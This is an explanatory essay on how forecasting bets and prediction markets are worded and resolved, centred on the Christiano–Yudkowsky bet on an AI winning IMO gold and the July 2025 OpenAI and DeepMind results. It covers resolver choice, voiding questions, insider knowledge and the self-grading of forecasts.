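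The standard "would not let a client sign it" still depends partly on each lawyer's taste, but if the lawyers only checked for listed errors, an unreadable translation could pass. Before they see any leases that count towards the bet, the lawyers can practise on ten others and discuss where they disagree.

The biggest problem is the cost of the lawyers' time. Two lawyers who each spend an hour on each of 120 translations would work 240 hours to settle a bet in which Ana risks $200 to win $100. Carla could end the test after the sixth rejection, subject to any appeal, but testing a good system would still take nearly all of those hours. Ana and Ben would do better to find a law firm that is already planning such a test for its own use, and bet on the result.

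## Applying the terms: who decides, and what happens in a dispute

Suppose both lawyers in Ana and Ben's bet accept 96 of the 100 translated leases, one more than Ana needs. Carla, who runs the test, then finds that three of the landlords are one company under different names. The terms require 100 different landlords, so Ben wants the result thrown out. Ana replies that the rule was meant to stop a system from winning on copies of one template, and that these three leases have nothing in common. If Carla drops two of them, Ana has 94 accepted translations out of 98. That is 96%, which would meet a 95% standard, but the terms require at least 95 accepted translations.

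Carla has to choose between following the wording of the terms and following their purpose, which is what the bettors wanted to find out. One reason to follow the wording is that Ana and Ben agreed to it and set their odds to fit it. Another is that if Carla can go beyond the wording, each of them will argue for whichever purpose helps them win. In a public market, strangers have bet on the text and may have no other evidence of what its writer meant.

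The argument for following the purpose of the terms is that nobody can foresee every situation when writing them. If Ana loses because of a landlord's company structure, nobody learns whether the system can translate leases, and the money goes to whoever is better at finding loopholes.

A resolver can follow the bet's wording where it clearly covers the case. Where it doesn't, it helps to ask whether either bettor would have wanted different odds if someone had raised the problem beforehand. Carla can reasonably count all the leases because Ben would hardly have cared about three related landlords in 100, though he would have cared about 50.

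### The olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students, who have four and a half hours a day for two days to solve three problems a day, each worth seven points. In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how soon an AI could win a gold medal. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave a probability of under 8% for himself and over 16% for Yudkowsky that an AI "made before the IMO" would win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. They bet "epistemic credit", their standing as forecasters, instead of money.

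The post took its time limits and other conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. The challenge also required developers to release the system as open source before the contest began. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said he was predicting that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's summary of the bet kept "made before the IMO", so their descriptions of the bet differed.

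In 2025, before that year's contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the bet in a long comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The table shows the main choices:

| Open point | Looser reading | Stricter reading | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | A company may keep its system private | Developers must publish it before the contest | A credible public announcement is enough |
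| Date | The capability exists by the end of 2025 | The system is older than the contest | Built before 15 July 2025 |
| Paper | A new model may take an old paper | The system must be older than the paper | Only the 2025 paper counts |
| Marking | Partial marks can add up to a gold | Only complete solutions count | Complete solutions only, but a company may grade its own if the result looks defensible |

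Traders had already argued about whether results on past IMO problems should count. One wanted to count a new OpenAI model if it reached gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them, because this would settle the bet "at least in spirit". Another, who had bet 10,000 units of Manifold's play money on No, replied by quoting the words "built before the IMO". In the Manifold discussion, Christiano sided with the stricter reading. That reading makes practical sense because solutions appear online within a day or so of the contest, and a later model may have trained on them.

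Christiano also limited attempts. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the one that won, but a system could generate many proofs if the system itself chose which to submit. Without this limit, a system with a 3% chance of gold on each independent attempt would have a 95% chance of at least one gold in a hundred attempts. Luck could still affect the bet, because Christiano would have accepted a success by any one of a hundred companies with their own computers. The chance of at least one gold among them would also be 95% if each had an independent 3% chance.

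Christiano said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if AI systems had until the end of 2025 to attempt that year's paper. Because he would have wanted different odds, the two readings of the deadline were different bets. He accepted this, writing that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on a late attempt, "we just weren't predicting the same event".

One bettor wrote the clarification alone, more than three years after the bet began, which was a weakness. But he wrote it before anyone had taken the 2025 exam, and several of his rules favoured Yudkowsky. For instance, if a company attempted the problems within a week, he would assume it had not adjusted its system after seeing them unless something clearly suggested otherwise.

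### The results of July 2025

The students sat their papers on 15 and 16 July. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and said it had followed the students' rules, with no tools or internet (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google DeepMind announced its result on 21 July. Each company reported 35 points out of 42, with complete solutions to the first five problems and no points on the sixth.

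The threshold for gold was also 35, so either system would have missed it if the graders had deducted one more mark. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark each proof separately and then agree on a score, and it published the proofs. DeepMind submitted its answers to the IMO's own coordinators, who used the same criteria as for students. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) notes that the IMO confirmed the answers but did not validate the system or the process behind them.

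The official marks therefore settle whether DeepMind's proofs were right. Outsiders had to rely on each company's own account of the time limit, the number of attempts and the date of the system. Both announcements came within a week of the contest, so Christiano's assumption in the companies' favour applied.

DeepMind had given its model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general tips on olympiad questions. The model also explored several solutions at once before giving an answer. None of this broke Christiano's rules, although a student would not have been allowed to bring the collection into the exam.

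The time rule mattered more in 2024, when DeepMind's systems scored 28, one point below gold. They needed two to three days of computing, and experts had to translate the problems into formal language. With one more point, the systems would have had a gold score but still not met the terms of the bet.

The companies also disagreed about when they were free to announce their results. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the IMO's board had asked companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had been recognized. Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked his company only to wait until after the award ceremony. The order of the announcements had no effect on the bet.

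Readers of Christiano's post disagreed at first about whether OpenAI's announcement met the bet's terms. One thought it came very close but did not yet meet them, and another thought it showed the "technical capability" that Yudkowsky had predicted. A commenter later reported that the Manifold market had resolved to Yes "with Paul confirming". Because Christiano was confirming his own loss, his confirmation is better evidence than a claim of victory from Yudkowsky would have been.

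### One event, several answers

Other markets on the same contest had different terms, and some of them pointed to the opposite outcome:

| Market | What Yes required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, linked to the bet | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges that an AI succeeded | Yes |
| Manifold, cash-prize version | The same | N/A, before the 2025 contest |
| Manifold, one-month limit | Gold on the 2025 paper within the students' time limits, reported by 20 August | The terms point to Yes |
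| Manifold, public models | Gold by a model that people outside its developer could use before the contest | No |
| Polymarket | The IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize shows that an AI has won | The last prices point to No |

The linked market's rule favored Yes. Its creator said in a comment on the Manifold page that either Christiano's or Yudkowsky's word would be enough for Yes, even if the other disagreed. Suppose no AI had met the terms, and each man had a 20% chance of mistakenly saying that one had. If their mistakes were independent, the market would have had a 36% chance of wrongly resolving to Yes. A fairer rule would have resolved the market to Yes if Christiano conceded and to No if Yudkowsky conceded, and otherwise let a third person decide.

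Some copies of that market's page show "Resolved N/A" on 9 December. That label belongs to the version with cash prizes, and the date must be in 2024, before the medals, because commenters on the same page still refer to the 2025 contest as a future event. A trader asked why the cash-prize version had closed and was told that its criteria were "not really good enough" for such a market and that Manifold had added the prizes in haste. The play-money version stayed open and resolved to Yes in 2025.

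Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* had clearer terms. It allowed only the 2025 paper, banned internet access and required reliable publications to report the result within a month. That left time for marking but little time for the solutions to get into a new model's training data. DeepMind's result appeared 30 days before the deadline and seems to meet every condition.

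Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to No on 29 July. Its creator relied on MathArena's tests of the public models, none of which came close to gold. A trader objected that a new paper claimed success with an older model. The creator answered that the paper's researchers had given the model hints, and that people who already know the solutions can unintentionally steer a model towards them.

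In Manifold's market *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, traders argued about whether an old model still counted if someone wrote its harness after the contest. If the system under test includes the harness, the system is newer than the problems even when the model is older. The trader who wanted to exclude such systems admitted that he was not "a disinterested party".

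The market most likely to surprise a casual reader was on Polymarket, where people trade with real money. According to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, the opening sentence of the market's terms said it would resolve Yes if "any AI" won a gold medal by the end of the year. But the resolution sources were the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a competition for open-source systems, and OpenAI and DeepMind had entered neither. In the last trades, a Yes share cost 0.1 cents and a No share 99.9 cents, even though both companies had announced gold scores. The market had a volume of about $1 million, so a trader who read only the opening sentence could have lost a lot of money.

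Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows that the next year's market had the same wording and the same two sources. Yes shares traded at 82 cents and would pay out only if an AI won gold and one of the two sources recognised it.

qumeric (2022), in *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, asked Metaculus forecasters the equivalent question about the informatics olympiad, a programming contest. The question resolved to 3 February 2025. The contest takes place in the summer, so the resolver presumably accepted a gold-medal score on past problems, which Christiano's rule would have excluded.

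### What the result is worth as evidence

Christiano worked out in advance how much either result should change people's opinion of the two forecasters. The usual method compares the probabilities they gave to what happened. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky's 16% is twice Christiano's 8%. If none does, Christiano's 92% is slightly more than Yudkowsky's 84%. The evidence can be measured in bits, where one bit doubles the odds:

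gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

no gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits for Christiano, or about an eighth of a bit

Someone who had thought the two men equally good forecasters should therefore now favour Yudkowsky's judgement by two to one. If there had been no gold medal, they should have favoured Christiano's by only 1.1 to one, because both men had thought gold unlikely.

Christiano invited Yudkowsky to state a higher probability if he wanted more credit for a win. If Yudkowsky had said 30%, a gold would have earned him 1.9 bits, but no gold would have earned Christiano 0.4 bits. If we leave Yudkowsky at 16% and use the 10% that Christiano would have given for the looser deadline, the gold earns Yudkowsky only 0.7 bits. The choice of reading can therefore change the value of a bet even when it doesn't change the winner.

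A single bet of this kind gives little evidence about who is the better forecaster. If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, he would gain one bit 16% of the time and lose 0.13 bits the rest of the time, for an average gain of 0.05 bits. He would need about 20 independent bets like this one to expect a total gain of one bit. Christiano made the same point less formally, writing that he would have preferred a larger portfolio of bets.

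He also gave reasons to adjust by less than the formula suggests:

- The bet compared a few hours of thought by each man. Observers mostly want to know which of them has the better general picture of AI, and this result is only loosely related to that.
- Other evidence about their forecasting may overlap with this bet, so counting it all in full would count some of it twice.
- Neither man had especially careful views about olympiad problems. Christiano had raised his own probability a lot in the week of the original argument, after looking at past papers, without any news about AI.

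A reader suggested multiplying the odds by only 1.05 after a gold medal and 1.005 after a failure. Christiano agreed that doubling the odds was unreasonable as a general instruction and moved it to a footnote. Doubling is right for someone who judges each man's expertise solely by the probability he gave, but hardly anyone should judge it that way.

Christiano also expected that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. But by 2025 he had already seen public progress in mathematics near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, so part of that increase should have come before July.

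How much evidence of progress the medal added depends on how hard the problems were. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had managed. The contest therefore had almost no problems at the difficulty that would have revealed an improvement. Epoch AI had warned about this beforehand in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), which called medals "a fickle metric".

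Christiano knew that too. He thought that a system that could do only the easiest problems and a few mechanical types would get gold in 10–20% of years, which gives it a 27–49% chance of at least one gold over three contests. He had therefore made a separate prediction, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Under his rule for picking that problem, it was the sixth in 2025, which neither company's system solved. He was right, but Yudkowsky had given no probability for it, so the result can't be used to compare them.

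### Choosing a resolver

The two bettors know better than anyone what they meant, and they can settle quickly if the loser is honest. When Manifold's traders asked Yudkowsky whether he would rule on difficult cases, he said that he and Christiano would probably work out how the bet had settled. That worked because the July results satisfied both men's readings of the terms. If the only gold had come from a system finished in November, they would have sincerely disagreed about who had won, with no one to decide between them.

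A named judge such as Gwern, who ruled on the image bet, avoids this problem as long as the bettors go to the judge. The judge should also have no stake in the outcome. In small online markets, the resolver is often the person who wrote the question, and that person may have traded on it.

The creator of the public-models market offered an unusual safeguard, in effect a bet on his own ruling. If someone found a prompting method that got one of the old models to gold on the 2025 problems, and the same method reached gold or nearly so in 2026, he would be happy to pay every Yes bettor twice what they would have won. Including the 2026 problems was clever, because nobody could have written the prompts with those solutions in mind. But traders had to trust him to pay, and the offer would not have helped a trader with a different objection.

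Platform staff can apply the same rules to many questions and usually care more about the platform's reputation than about any one result. But they may know little about the subject, and a platform may add features to a question before checking its terms, as Manifold did with the cash prizes.

On some platforms, people who hold a digital token can vote on disputed outcomes. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket UMASportsOracle Audit* describes how Polymarket uses a system called UMA to resolve sports markets. In UMA's general design, someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit. The proposal stands unless someone challenges it in time, and if a dispute goes far enough, UMA's token holders vote.

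No single official controls such a vote, but a voter may also own shares in the market. If the olympiad market had gone to a vote, a token holder with 10,000 Yes shares would have had $10,000 depending on whether "any AI" outweighed the two named sources. UMA rewards those who vote with the majority and penalises the rest. This discourages a lone voter from cheating, but it also encourages people to guess how others will vote instead of working out which answer is right.

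A leaderboard leaves much less to argue about. If the terms name the table and the exact time, anyone can look up who was first. People can still dispute how the operator runs it. LMArena's ranking changed when the site corrected for style, so a bet that named only "the LMArena ranking" could have had two winners. The terms would also need to say which models count, because the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on LMArena differed from the one it released to the public.

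Language models are the cheapest resolvers, and forecasters have begun using them to check whether predictions came true. *Hurtling through 2026* used two. A model can read long terms and search for news in minutes, but it may lack information about recent events, and its answer can depend on how the question is worded. A model that dismisses a new result as a hallucination, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with one of OpenAI's, could resolve a prediction as No when the event did happen.

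Testing a model on questions that people have already settled is a sensible check, but the overall success rate can mislead. Suppose the model agrees with the official outcome on 190 of 200 questions, or 95%. If 20 of those questions were hard and all ten mistakes were among them, the model did no better than a coin toss on the only questions that need a resolver. It is safer to have the model collect the evidence and quote the relevant terms, and to have a person decide whenever either side objects.

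### Cancelling a question

A resolver who can't reach a fair answer may void the question and return everyone's stakes. This makes sense when the source has disappeared or the terms contradict each other, as they might for a bet on the Loebner Prize. But returning the stakes favors the losing side. Someone who bought a Yes share at 40 cents and could now sell it for 90 gets only 40 cents back. The losing side therefore has a reason to exaggerate every ambiguity.

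Manifold cancelled its cash-prize version in December 2024, seven months before the contest, when nobody knew who would win. Traders whose shares had risen in price still lost that gain, but the platform could not have been protecting the losers. Cancelling after the medals were awarded would have looked much worse, even for the same reason.

If it was unclear how the olympiad's graders would mark an AI's proofs, and nobody had a defensible claim to gold, Christiano planned to resolve to his own probability that the proofs deserved gold. In a market resolved this way, a judgement of 70% would pay 70 cents for each Yes share and 30 cents for each No share. This uses more of the evidence than a refund does. It also gives the resolver more power, because raising the probability from 60% to 70% shifts money and is hard to prove wrong.

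### Bettors who know or control the outcome

The people who ran the two olympiad systems knew the results before the public did. Manifold's market was at 45% at one point in 2025 and jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. If the market had used real money, an employee who bought shares at 45 cents and held them until they paid a dollar would have more than doubled their money.

An insider in a market takes money from other traders but makes the price more accurate. Inside knowledge is more harmful in a bet meant to compare two forecasters. If Yudkowsky had seen OpenAI's proofs before choosing his number, his win would have been no evidence of his ability to predict. Bettors can address this by disclosing relevant private information when they agree on the terms, and again if they change the stakes.

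A company can also affect the result without cheating. One trader pointed out that DeepMind might decide not to run its system on the 2025 problems. In the market with a one-month limit, a company could have changed the result from Yes to No by delaying its announcement until 21 August, provided no other company had reported a gold. Traders also wondered whether the olympiad's organisers would choose problems awkward for AI. A bet on a capability should therefore exclude people who can decide whether or when the test happens, or at least require them to say that they have a stake.

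### Grading one's own forecasts

Forecasters often mark their own predictions, since few other people care enough to do it. When Christiano marked his, he pointed out that his first guesses in 2021 had been more extreme than the 8% he finally gave, which made him look worse. A reader can give more weight to such an admission than to a generous mark, such as Alexander's early three out of five for Imagen.

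The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts for 2025 from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. Anyone grading such a scenario has to decide which sentences were predictions and how to score those that came partly true. Suppose an author finds 20 predictions and marks 12 right, four wrong and four partly right. The score is 60% if the partial ones count as wrong, 70% if each counts as half and 75% if the author leaves them out.

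Predictions that come true late are also hard to mark. Suppose a scenario has a benchmark score rising from 40% to 80% within a year, and it reaches only 68%. The forecast was wrong, but progress went at 70% of the predicted pace. The pace is more useful to someone planning for the next few years. Marking by pace also favors the author, because a forecast with no fixed deadline is very hard to prove wrong. An author can limit this advantage by publishing the predictions and the marking rule with the scenario, and by asking someone who disagrees with the scenario to mark the same predictions.
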